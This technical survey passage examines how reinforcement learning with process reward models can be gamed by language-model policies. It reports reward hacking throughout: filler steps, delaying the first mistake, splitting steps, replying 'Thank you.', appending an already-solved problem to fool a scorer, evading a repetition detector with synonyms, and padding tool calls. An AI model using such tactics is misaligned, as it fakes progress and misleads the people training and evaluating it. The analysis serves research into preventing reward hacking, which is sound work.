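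Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, with $\ln S$ as the potential. The shaping guarantee doesn't apply to these runs because, without an outcome reward, they have no original task reward for shaping to preserve, and their final potential isn't zero. The rewards add up to $\ln S_n$, so the policy learns to write whatever the CRM scores as valid. If the final potential were zero, the total would always be zero and the policy would learn nothing from it.

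The second reported sign of healthy training is also open to doubt. Phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" became more frequent as accuracy rose during the CRM run, while they barely increased with ordinary PRM scores. But counting phrases can't distinguish real checking from filler.

Training a PRM to locate the first mistake doesn't prevent hacking under every rule for combining step scores. When *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* combined its supervised PRM's scores by taking the minimum, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 iterations. That PRM learned from different labels, and its training didn't include the $-\ln(1-S_n)$ term, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

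### Multiplying a fixed number of factors

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the problem with length because the policy can't change how many factors are multiplied. Both of its training stages use products.

The first stage is for problems that the policy gets right less than half the time. A prompt divides each of these into $m$ sub-questions with known answers, which the policy doesn't see. Let $\Pi_i$ be 1 if the policy's first $i$ sub-answers are all right and 0 otherwise, which makes it a product of right-or-wrong checks. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right final answer, the reward is

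$$\frac{0.5}{m}\,(\Pi_1 + \dots + \Pi_m) \;+\; 0.5\,\Pi_m\,c .$$

If the sub-questions for the shirt problem asked for the price of three shirts, the discount and the discounted price, the answers 60, 6 and 56 would earn 0.33. Padding can't raise this score because the prompt sets $m$. The partial credit also keeps the learning signal from vanishing when no answer in a group is completely right.

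Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on 2,400 problems and compared this reward with simpler ones. The accuracies are averages over four benchmarks.

| First-stage reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward on the original problems | 55.80% |
| Sub-questions in the prompt, reward for the final answer only | 57.63% |
| Sub-questions, separate reward for each right answer | 60.19% |
| Sub-questions, product reward | 65.86% |

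Rewarding a sub-answer only if the earlier ones were also right added 5.7 points over rewarding each one separately. This is the clearest result in favour of multiplying, but it relies on exact checks against known answers, not on a PRM's estimates. Gan and colleagues' test-writing experiment also fixed the stages of the reasoning but used PRM scores, and multiplying them beat the outcome reward by only three tasks out of 437.

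The second stage tries to make correct solutions more efficient. A wrong answer earns nothing. For a right one, a language model acting as judge divides the reasoning into $N$ steps and labels each as useful, mechanical, redundant, an unnecessary reversal, or an error. The reward is

$$u \;\times\; (1-0.05\,m_s)(1-0.20\,d)(1-0.25\,v)(1-0.40\,e) \;\times\; \frac{1}{1+0.5\ln(N+1)} ,$$

where $u$, $m_s$, $d$, $v$ and $e$ are the proportions of steps with those five labels, in that order. Liu and colleagues chose bounded penalties so that a single category couldn't reduce the whole reward to zero. Each penalty applies to a proportion, so there are four of them whether the answer has five steps or fifty. The number of steps matters only through the last factor, which falls slowly, from 0.40 at 20 steps to 0.35 at 40. Deleting blank lines wouldn't lower $N$ either, because the judge decides where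 steps begin and end.

Padding can still raise the reward if the judge mislabels filler steps as useful. For example, a four-step answer with two useful steps and two mechanical ones earns 0.27. Adding two fillers raises the reward to 0.33 if the judge labels them useful, because $u$ is a mean and the mechanical steps become a smaller share of the answer. If the judge labels them redundant, the reward falls to 0.16.

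Removing parts of the formula changed both accuracy and length:

| Second-stage reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 65.86% | 6,948 |
| Full formula | 66.35% | 5,815 |
| Without the useful-step proportion | 58.81% | 4,281 |
| Without the four penalties | 60.86% | 5,328 |
| Without the step-count factor | 63.33% | 7,882 |

The full formula raised accuracy by only half a point but shortened the answers by 16%. Every reduced version left the policy less accurate than it was before the second stage. Without the useful-step proportion, the reward for a correct answer depended mainly on how short it was, and the policy shortened its answers by more than a third and lost seven points of accuracy. Without the step-count factor, the answers grew longer than they had been at the start, as one would expect if the policy was adding steps to dilute its weaker ones. The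 benchmarks are small, and a single AIME problem can move the average by 0.8 points, so the half-point gain could be noise, but the losses of five and seven points are less likely to be.

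## Does crediting only the steps before the first mistake avoid the problem?

Two methods from 2026 use the scorer only to find the first wrong step in a failed answer, rather than to rate every step. The trainer then treats the text before that step more favourably than the text after it. In the shirt answer, steps 1 and 2 would get better treatment than the wrong subtraction and the delivery step after it. PRM benchmarks such as ProcessBench already test this skill, and identifying the first mistake is easier than deciding whether a step deserves 0.7 or 0.8.

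Neither method adds up step scores, so a filler step no longer contributes a score of its own. But the policy can still gain by delaying its first mistake, for example by writing filler before it.

### The fraction of correct steps

An earlier reward shows this incentive in its simplest form. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, wanted GRPO to learn from questions that every answer in a group gets wrong. A language model acting as judge finds the first mistake in each answer, with a reference solution to help it. If $k$ of the $n$ steps come before the mistake, the wrong answer earns

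$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-10\,(k/n-0.5)\right)} ,$$

and a right answer earns 1. Filler before the mistake raises $k$ and $n$ together, which raises the fraction. Filler after the mistake raises only $n$, which lowers it.

| Version of the shirt answer | Steps before the mistake | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Two fillers before the mistake | 4 of 6 | 0.84 |
| Two fillers at the end | 2 of 6 | 0.16 |
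| Splitting step 1 | 3 of 5 | 0.73 |
| Merging steps 2 and 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.16 |
| Leaving out step 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.84 |
| Mistake corrected | No mistake | 1 |

A policy that doesn't solve the problem could still raise this reward by padding the start of its answer and stopping soon after the first mistake, and it would do even better by never reaching a mistake. An answer that runs out of tokens before making a mistake has a fraction of 1 and receives 0.99. Chen and colleagues regard such unfinished answers as especially useful for training, and they often are, but the same formula would also reward correct but useless steps that continue up to the token limit.

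Their training schedule limits the damage by using this reward only in groups with no right answer, and only for the first three of 12 epochs. For a 7-billion-parameter policy distilled from DeepSeek-R1, average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks was 63.7% with GRPO and between 64.9% and 66.2% with the new reward, depending on the judge. These gains show that the reward can help, but we can't tell from accuracy whether the policy also padded the start of its solutions.

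### One reward for the correct opening

*Save the Good Prefix* proposes Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), which uses fixed rewards rather than a fraction. A right answer gets a reward of 1 at its last token. A wrong answer gets a smaller reward $\alpha$, set to 0.5, at the last token before its first mistake. If the PRM finds no mistake in a wrong answer, it gets no reward.

The policy receives $\alpha$ once, however many steps the opening has. All six wrong versions of the shirt answer in the table above would earn 0.5, and so would an opening of 20 steps. Before the trainer subtracts a baseline, every token in the opening has a return of 0.5 and every token from the mistake onwards has a return of 0.

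The argument for crediting the steps before the first mistake is that wrong answers often start well. The researchers examined 3,000 wrong rollouts from the first three epochs of training Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. The PRM found at least one correct step before the first mistake in 88% of them, and the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average.

To see whether these openings were useful, they had the policy continue from them on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The policy had failed eight of the problems in all 32 ordinary attempts, but solved each at least once when it continued from one of its own correct openings. Only one problem was solved in ordinary attempts but never from an opening. The comparison favors the openings, though, because the policy got 32 attempts from each one, so a problem with 32 failed answers could get up to 1,024 continuations.

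A theorem in the same work gives stronger support for crediting the steps before the first mistake, but under simpler conditions. For problems with $H$ steps, two choices at each step and a single correct path, the number of samples needed grows roughly as $2^H/H$ with an outcome reward and roughly in proportion to $H$ when the correct opening is rewarded. The theorem doesn't cover padding, because every path has the same length.

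### What a longer opening still changes

VPPO caps the total reward for a failed answer, but the policy learns from the return at each token. Suppose the policy has written steps 1 and 2 of the shirt answer. If it makes the wrong subtraction next, that step has a return of 0. If it first writes "We should keep this discount in mind" and then makes the same mistake, the filler has a return of 0.5. Training therefore favours the filler, even though both answers have a total reward of 0.5.

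The same mismatch lets filler gain reward under Delta. Here, the filler receives the reward of 0.5 that would otherwise have come at the end of step 2.

The gain shrinks as the policy gets better at the problem. If the next real step will be right with probability $p$ and will then lead to the right answer, writing a filler first raises the expected return by

$$(1-p)\,\alpha .$$

Delaying the next step with filler gains a policy the full 0.5 if it expects that step to fail, and nothing if it is sure of the step. The policy faces the same choice again after each filler step. The token limit is one thing that stops it from delaying indefinitely, because an answer that runs out of room before making a detectable mistake earns nothing.

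A longer opening also affects the baseline. VPPO averages the returns within each answer, then averages over the group. If a share $\mu$ of the answers is right and correct openings take up a share $f$ of the tokens in the wrong ones, the advantage of a token in an opening is

$$\alpha - \left[\,\mu + (1-\mu)\,\alpha f\,\right] .$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $f$ at 0.34, this is positive as long as fewer than about 40% of the answers are right. If padding raises $f$ to 0.8, the limit falls to about 17%. The rising baseline weakens the reinforcement of openings, though that reinforcement never turns negative in a group with no right answers. The baseline also doesn't change the gap of 0.5 between the last token before a mistake and the first token of the mistake. For the strongest of its three policies, VPPO replaces negative advantages in the opening with zero, which can narrow that gap but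 also means training never discourages text in the opening.

### Trimming the end of the opening

The first version of VPPO rewarded all the steps before the first mistake, which caused step inflation. The policy labeled its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and it learned to make each step a single short sentence. On a question about two linear functions and an inverse, it used 26 steps to reach the same answer that the final version of VPPO reached in four.

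*Save the Good Prefix* explains this as a way to keep correct text from being counted as part of a wrong step. If the policy merges steps 2 and 3 of the shirt answer, the whole line counts as wrong, but splitting them again makes step 2 part of the rewarded opening.

The remedy is to give no reward to the last tokens before the first mistake. The version that worked best leaves out as many tokens as the prompt contains. With this change, the number of steps on AIME 2025 stayed stable during training.

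| Rewarded part of a wrong answer | Average accuracy, Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|
| None, outcome reward alone | 33.7% |
| Whole correct opening | 34.4% |
| Opening without its last tokens, cut equal to 10% of the answer | 34.5% |
| Opening without its last 200 tokens | 34.9% |
| Opening without its last tokens, cut equal to the prompt's length | 35.4% |

The trim works because pieces split off from a wrong step sit just before the mistake, in the unrewarded stretch, so training discourages them along with the mistake. But this stretch moves with the mistake. Once the opening is longer than the cut, a policy that pushes its mistake back by 100 tokens still gains 100 rewarded tokens. Filler well ahead of the mistake therefore still gets the full reward. *Save the Good Prefix* describes the trim as a mitigation and calls for a more principled solution.

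The method also relies on the PRM correctly locating the first mistake. The researchers treated the first step scoring below 0.8 as the first mistake and checked this on 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers. The PRM chose the correct step 63.2% of the time, an earlier one 25.0% of the time and a later one 7.3% of the time, and found no mistake in the remaining 4.5%. Most of these errors are safe because only a late choice rewards wrong steps. However, the solutions came from models that hadn't trained against this PRM, and a policy that has may make mistakes that are harder for the PRM to detect.

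### VPPO against other rewards

VPPO did better on average across eight mathematics benchmarks than the other rewards it was compared with. GRPO normally divides by the group's standard deviation and VPPO doesn't, so the third column is the fairer comparison with an outcome reward.

| Policy | Outcome reward | Outcome reward, no division | Fraction of correct steps | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.0% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
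| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 43.3% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

VPPO beat the fairer baseline by 1.0 to 1.5 points. For Qwen3-8B-Base, three quarters of that lead came from a single competition set, where accuracy rose from 6.7% to 12.9%. VPPO also beat the mean step score mixed with an outcome reward by 2.8 to 5.0 points.

The column for the fraction of correct steps is a weak test of that reward. With Chen and colleagues' constants, a wrong answer can earn from about 0.01 to 0.99. With the formula and constants that *Save the Good Prefix* reports for its comparison, a wrong answer earns less than 0.00005, so the fraction makes practically no difference in a group with some right answers.

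The size of $\alpha$ mattered only when it came close to the reward for a right answer. Average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base was 35.3% with $\alpha$ at 0.3 and 35.4% at both 0.5 and 0.7, but fell to 33.0% at 0.9, lower than with the outcome reward alone.

### Cliff

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose language model as a teacher instead of a PRM. The teacher first solves the problem itself. If its answer is right, it compares each of the policy's answers with its own solution and marks the first mistake. Otherwise, training on that problem falls back to ordinary GRPO.

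Cliff sets the advantages directly. With a share $\mu$ of the group right, GRPO's usual advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)} .$$

Cliff then gives each token one of three values:

$$A = \begin{cases} A_{\text{right}} - b & \text{in a right answer,} \\ \lambda A_{\text{right}} - b & \text{in a wrong answer, before the first mistake,} \\ A_{\text{wrong}} - b & \text{in a wrong answer, from the first mistake on.} \end{cases}$$

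The weight $\lambda$ sets how much credit the valid part of a wrong answer gets. The offset $b$ makes the advantages average zero over all tokens in the group. Suppose half the answers are right, all have the same length, and each wrong one goes wrong halfway through:

| Setting | Right answer | Before the mistake | From the mistake on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
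| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.63 | 0.13 | −1.38 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

At $\lambda = 1$, a token in the valid part of a wrong answer gets as much credit as a token in a right answer. At $\lambda = 0$, the setting used in the main experiments, the valid part gets a mild penalty.

### Two conditions against length gaming

Han and colleagues give two conditions that together rule out gaming by length. Both use an answer's total advantage, added up over its tokens.

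The first condition is that a right answer always has a higher total than a wrong one. The hardest case is a wrong answer whose valid part fills almost the whole token limit $L_{\max}$. If right answers average $L_{\text{right}}$ tokens, the condition holds when

$$\lambda < \frac{L_{\text{right}}}{L_{\max}} ,$$

which was about 0.3 in their runs. At $\lambda = 1$ in the example above, a wrong answer of this kind would total more than three times as much as an average right one.

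The second condition is that a wrong answer can't raise its total by lengthening its valid part. This requires the valid part's advantage to be zero or negative:

$$\lambda A_{\text{right}} - b \le 0, \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda \le \frac{b}{A_{\text{right}}} .$$

The offset was about 0.05 in practice, so $\lambda$ has to be close to zero.

Cliff also treats any answer that reaches the token limit as wrong from its first token, a safeguard that the fraction of correct steps lacks. Without this rule, a teacher might find no mistake in an endless answer and mark nearly all of it as valid.

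The derivation assumes that $b$ is positive, but it can be negative. Suppose half the answers are right and have 400 tokens each, while the other half have 1,000 tokens each and go wrong after 300. Then $b$ is about −0.21, and the valid part of a wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.21 even at $\lambda = 0$. Han and colleagues leave this case out because a negative $b$ means the group as a whole pushes the policy towards shorter answers. The second condition still fails for the wrong answers in that group.

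Even with a positive $b$, the conditions don't remove the incentive to delay. They concern the sign and size of an answer's total, but the policy learns by comparing the options at each point. At $\lambda = 0$ in the example, writing filler before a mistake has an advantage of −0.25 and making the mistake at once has −1.25, so training still favors the filler. Ordinary GRPO gives both −1, so it favors neither. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 multiplies the preference for filler by $\mu$, which is a half when half the group is right and a quarter when a quarter is.

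Under Cliff, a later mistake is always better than an earlier one, which Han and colleagues list as a strength. This is reasonable if the policy has made progress in between, but adding filler delays a mistake just as well.

### Testing the weight on the valid part

The test of $\lambda$ used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and the strongest teacher, a frontier model. Accuracy and length are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

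| Setting | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 61.68% | 1,279 |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 65.66% | 1,506 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 64.67% | 1,481 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 63.98% | 1,959 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 made answers 30% longer and 1.7 points less accurate. Han and colleagues attribute this to length gaming, and the drop in accuracy fits that explanation, since useful extra reasoning should have raised accuracy. The result at $\lambda = 0.5$ fits less well, because this setting violates both conditions but produced slightly shorter answers than $\lambda = 0$. The conditions may be stricter than necessary, or differences this small may be noise.

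At $\lambda = 0$, answers were still 18% longer than with GRPO but 4 points more accurate, so much of the extra length may have been useful. Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from locating the mistake. When the same teacher only judged whether each whole answer was right, accuracy was 62.37%. But locating the mistake didn't help Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on programming problems, where it scored 24.93% with Cliff and 24.94% with the teacher's overall verdict.

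Cliff has another safeguard that these tests don't isolate. It skips questions where every answer is wrong, so whenever it credits the valid part of a failed answer, the same group also contains a right answer. That right answer has a higher advantage per token as long as $\lambda$ is below 1. VPPO and the fraction of correct steps both give credit even in groups where every answer is wrong, so the policy can gain from delaying a mistake when the group has no right answer with a higher advantage.

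### When is a longer valid part gaming?

Han and colleagues argue that training can be sound even if the second condition fails. They consider lengthening the valid part to be gaming only if the added text is padding or repetition. If it is real reasoning that takes the answer further before the first mistake, they think Cliff should reward it. They argue that the teacher's verdict distinguishes the two cases.

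The distinction is sound, but the teacher can't fully draw it under its instructions. Under its prompt, the teacher should flag repetition and gibberish but never a step that is "merely unnecessary, verbose, or informal", and it should treat a step as correct when in doubt. "We should keep this discount in mind" is true and unnecessary, so it would count as valid. The teacher can catch the crudest padding, such as the repeated lines Zhang and colleagues found, but it would accept filler that is varied and true.

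Telling the teacher to flag useless but harmless steps would also penalize any good steps after them, because Cliff penalizes everything from the flagged step on. The trainer would instead need a separate judgment of whether each step contributes anything, like the labels for redundant steps that Liu and colleagues use in *SCOPE-RL*.

The position of the first mistake also doesn't show whether the policy is reasoning better or gaming the reward. In training runs with Phi-4-mini, the first mistake moved to about the middle of the answer within 50 training steps and stayed there. Han and colleagues take this plateau as a sign of better reasoning. But filler at the start of an answer would also make the first mistake appear later, and answers became much longer early in the same runs. The policy's higher accuracy is better evidence that at least some of the change came from better reasoning.

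### Agents that never finish

In tasks with many separate actions, a policy can also put off its first mistake by avoiding an action that could turn out wrong. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for the turns before their first mistake. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, where each goal requires a fixed sequence of actions, success rose by 3.2 points over their baseline. On a simulated shopping site, the task score fell by 42 points because agents earned credit for sensible browsing without buying anything. On questions that required searching for documents, success fell to zero, and 96% of attempts never gave an answer.

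The team presents these early runs as motivation for a different method, not as controlled comparisons. Their reward also gave credit turn by turn, with more for the early turns. VPPO instead gives a single reward, and Cliff at $\lambda = 0$ adds no positive credit for the valid part. VPPO would also have given nothing to an agent that searched without making a detectable mistake. But a correct search is a step towards an answer, so a judge that looks only for mistakes would not flag an extra one.

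## What gaming survives once the reward is bounded?

Step scores can reward useless text for two separate reasons. The aggregation rule can give more reward for more steps, and the PRM can give a worthless step a high score. Both faults affected the padded answer that Gao and colleagues printed. The PRM scored its empty headings too high, and summing the scores rewarded emoji steps even though the PRM had scored them low.

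A better rule, such as the minimum, repairs only the first fault. Most PRMs read from left to right, so the first step's score doesn't depend on what comes later, and

$$\min(r_1,\dots,r_n) \le r_1 .$$

Under the minimum, cutting any answer off after its first step never lowers the reward. The same is true of the product and of capped scores. These rules remove the reason to write too much, but unless something else rewards finishing, the model can get the highest reward by writing only the single step that the PRM scores highest.

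### Empty answers

Cheng and colleagues saw this happen with PURE, their method of training on the lowest step score. With PRM scores as the only reward, training looked healthy until about step 270. Then the PRM reward kept rising while the share of right answers, which the team logged but didn't use as a reward, fell sharply. The run that summed the scores had collapsed at step 25, so training on the minimum lasted roughly ten times as long. Each step used 64 of about 8,000 problems, so the failure came early in the third pass through the data. Every run that relied on the PRM alone ended this way.

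The policy had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The PRM gave these replies high scores because it scores each step from only the question and the text so far, so it can't account for whether anything follows. Tiwari and colleagues' policy exploited a different PRM in much the same way, by writing one line that promised to solve the problem.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that scoring from the text so far suits search, where a program must judge a partial solution before the rest exists. It interprets the score as the chance that the final answer will be right, given that text. On this reading, the PRM is right to give "Thank you." a high score, because a capable model could still go on to solve the problem. The score becomes wrong only if the policy stops there, so better step labels alone are unlikely to prevent the error.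 A rule like the one in PROSE, which gives zero to any response without a readable final answer, would at least catch the empty replies.

The reward rises throughout training, so a developer can't use it to tell when to stop and needs known answers for at least some problems. A developer who kept the last checkpoint could end up with a model that outputs "thank you", whereas Cheng and colleagues' published accuracies come from the best checkpoint of each run.

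### Repetition that passes as correct

Another late failure occurred in a run that did use outcome rewards. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of outcome rewards and step scores, with the step scores counting double. Up to training step 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones, with no visible harm. At step 361, some correct answers also became highly repetitive and hit the 8,192-token limit. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply. Each training step was one policy update, so the collapse took about five updates.

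The answer checker compared only the final result, so it marked these answers as correct. The PRM failed to detect the repetition, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to a lack of such patterns in its training data. Taking the minimum doesn't help either, because repeating a good step doesn't change the lowest score. Training could then reward the whole text, including the repetition.

The team tried giving an outcome reward of 0 to highly repetitive answers, which they identified by looking for recurring stretches of text. This made little difference, because the policy switched to repeating the same content in near-synonyms. It's unclear how much the doubled step scores contributed to the collapse.

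### Known answers for a tenth of the problems

Outcome rewards were still the most useful addition to PURE. Cheng and colleagues added them for about 800 randomly chosen problems out of 8,000 and used only step scores for the rest. Training was about as stable as with outcome rewards on every problem. The published average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.3% to 53.3%.

| Benchmark | Minimum step score alone | With 800 known answers |
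|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Minerva Math | 38.2% | 37.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 44.7% | 44.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 60.0% | 82.5% |

The scores in the first column average 48.3%, not 49.3%, so the gain is 5 points and the PRM-only model is level with the one trained on outcome rewards alone. But 4.5 of those 5 points come from solving nine more problems on AMC 2023, which has only 40. The average over the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. *Logs of PURE* gives another reason for caution, because a run with known answers for all 8,000 problems reached 50.9%, less than the run with known answers for a tenth as many.

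The results for the other two models give a more believable estimate of the accuracy gain. The average rose from 45.6% to 47.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 40.3% to 43.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, without a jump on any one small benchmark. The evidence is stronger for better stability than for a large gain in accuracy.

### Why the weighting matters

Gao and colleagues rewarded right answers on every question, with five times the weight of a step score, and their summed run still collapsed. Outcome rewards on only a tenth of the problems could do more because the minimum limits how much the step scores can contribute. In the padded answer, a right result could have contributed only about 3% of the return. Under the minimum, the step scores contribute at most 1 however long the answer is, the same as a right answer earns when the trainer knows the solution.

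Suppose a real attempt earns $R_a$ from the step scores and an empty or padded answer earns $R_e$. If the trainer knows the answers to a fraction $f$ of the problems, a right answer earns $w$, and an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then attempting the problem pays better on average when

$$f\,w\,p > R_e - R_a .$$

If the step scores are summed, each filler step increases the right-hand side, so any fixed $w$ eventually becomes too small. If the minimum is used instead, the right-hand side can't exceed the range of the scores. The fraction $f$ matters even for problems without known answers, because the policy's input doesn't show which problems the trainer will check.

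The margin in Cheng and colleagues' run was still thin. With $f = 0.1$, $w = 1$ and $p = 0.8$, the reward from known answers outweighs a PRM score advantage for "Thank you." of up to 0.08. Doubling the step scores cuts that limit to 0.04. The margin may have been enough because the lowest step score in a sound solution is already high, so an empty reply gains little over it. It might not be enough on hard problems, where $p$ is low and the PRM gives some steps low scores.

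Summing step scores doesn't always overwhelm the outcome reward, as the stable summed run in *Logs of PURE* showed. The PRM in that run gave wrong steps negative scores, which probably reduced the reward the model could gain by padding.

### Scorers that see the whole answer

Cheng and colleagues suggest generative PRMs, which write out their judgment in words, as a remedy for empty answers. But *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) defines a generative PRM as one that judges a step from the question and the steps so far, so it still doesn't see the finished answer. To catch empty answers, the scorer also has to receive the finished answer.

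Rahman and colleagues trained a scorer that reads a complete solution, explains its judgment of each step and ends with a verdict on the whole, which serves as the reward. The policy trained on that verdict averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on known answers. It scored higher on all six, though by only one problem on each of the two AIME sets. Coin-flip rewards left accuracy unchanged, so not just any reward would have produced the improvement. The written explanations also helped. On three of the benchmarks, accuracy was 41.1% with them and 34.0% when the scorer only labelled the steps before its verdict.

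In early runs, the policy also exploited this scorer by adding an unrelated problem that it had already solved to the end of its answer. The scorer graded the added problem instead of the assigned one and gave a perfect score, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this with format rules that allow one final answer and no text after it.

They also tried a reward that uses the step verdicts as a filter. Only steps marked correct get credit in an answer the scorer accepts, and only steps marked wrong get blame in one it rejects. This gave the best result on the three benchmarks, 44.0%. But without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy padded its answers here too, because the scorer was weak on long solutions and so a long failed answer avoided most of the blame.

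Letting the scorer read the whole response helps only if the trainer uses a judgment about the whole response. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a scorer that reads the full response, labels each step and predicts whether the response is right. Each label is still based on whether the step is valid given the steps before it, so "Thank you." could be labeled valid even when the scorer correctly predicts that the response is wrong.

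A scorer can also rate whether a step was useful. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, a critic scores an agent's actions after the run has ended, using later actions as evidence, and gives a redundant action at most 0.2. Adding these scores to the outcome reward raised the success rate on computer tasks from 30.4% to 34.5%, averaged over three evaluation runs. The algorithm compares each score with the average for the group of runs, so it penalizes a redundant action only if the action scored below that average. The critic is also unreliable. On a benchmark of human-labelled actions, it found 57% of the bad ones, but only 31% of the actions it flagged were bad.

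### Retraining the scorer

As the policy changes, a fixed PRM has to score answers that look less and less like its training data. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend alternating between training the PRM and training the policy. PRIME and Tango (Zha and colleagues, 2025) already do this.

It's hard to tell how much this helps. Tango averages 49.5% on the five benchmarks for which Rahman and colleagues list its scores, and the policy trained with their own fixed scorer averages 48.9%. The figures come from separate papers, and Tango uses known answers while the fixed scorer doesn't. Accuracy also wouldn't show whether either policy padded its answers.

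Retraining can correct only the errors that the new labels expose. A reply of "Thank you." never contains the right answer, so a scorer retrained on outcomes should soon learn to mark it down. True but useless remarks in a correct solution, however, get good labels every time, no matter how often the developers retrain.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) has a similar limit. It trains a second model to insert errors into correct steps and trains the PRM to detect them. This should make the PRM better at finding subtle mistakes, but not at finding filler steps, which contain no mistakes.

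### Paying agents for each item once

Agents that use tools can pad their work with actions instead of sentences, for example by repeating a search. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, use a reward that doesn't pay for repeats. For every turn of a conversation, a language model writes a checklist of yes-or-no items with weights that add up to 1. One item asks whether the assistant offered a cheaper van after finding that the payments exceeded the user's budget. A step earns an item's weight only if

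- the item was unsatisfied before the step and satisfied after it, and
- all the items it depends on were already satisfied.

Running the same tool again adds no reward, and the total reward for a turn can't exceed 1. This bound depends on each item staying satisfied. If the judge withdrew a verdict and later restored it, the formula as written would reward that item twice.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 26.8% on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, up from 18.4% with supervised training on the same dialogues. The experiments don't compare giving the reward once with giving it every time, so the gain isn't evidence that giving it once helps.

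The team also tested how finely to assign credit. Training improved fastest at first when each step had its own advantage, but it also collapsed earliest, while training with one advantage for the whole conversation kept improving. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to noise in the judge's verdicts. The step-level version also credited every step taken while an item was open, provided that the agent satisfied the item later, so a needless tool call got the same credit for that item as a useful one.

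Other 2026 methods limit reward in similar ways. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) rewards a search agent for people, places and other entities that it finds or cites for the first time, with more for those closely linked to the answer. Finding the same entity again adds no reward. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei et al., 2026) checks concrete items such as equations and citations against fixed rules, and caps the total reward from these checks at 1 per run. Even with a capped total, dilution is possible if the checks share the reward equally, because a few trivial equations that pass will reduce the effect of one that fails, as they would under a mean.

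Rewarding each required action only once also doesn't penalize extra actions. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) measured the result with a 7-billion-parameter model learning to use chemistry tools. The reward was recall, the share of the required tool calls that the agent made. Recall counts each required call once and can't exceed 1, but it doesn't penalize other calls. After 100 training steps, the agent made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and about half of them repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of attempts, it reached its call limit without giving an answer.

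The agent had no reason to stop, because under recall any call with some chance of being a required one is worth making. The remedy was to count unnecessary calls against the agent, using the F1 score. If $h$ of an agent's $c$ calls are among the $g$ required ones, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{c+g} .$$

If an extra call has probability $q$ of being a required call the agent hasn't yet made, it raises the expected score only if $q > F_1/2$, where $F_1$ is the current score. An agent that has already made most of the right calls therefore needs to be fairly confident before it makes another. With F1 rewards, the average number of calls stayed within 0.1 of the number required, and the agent always finished.

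This penalty requires a list of the correct calls, which most tasks lack. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) instead penalises specific patterns. One of its rewards is for repeated attempts at a fix, and an agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. The paper therefore adds fixed checks for patterns such as consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing. A step that triggers a check gets −1 and every other step gets 0, so the agent can't gain reward from the checks. They catch only the patterns on the list, and Cheng and colleagues' policy evaded a repetition detector by changing the words.
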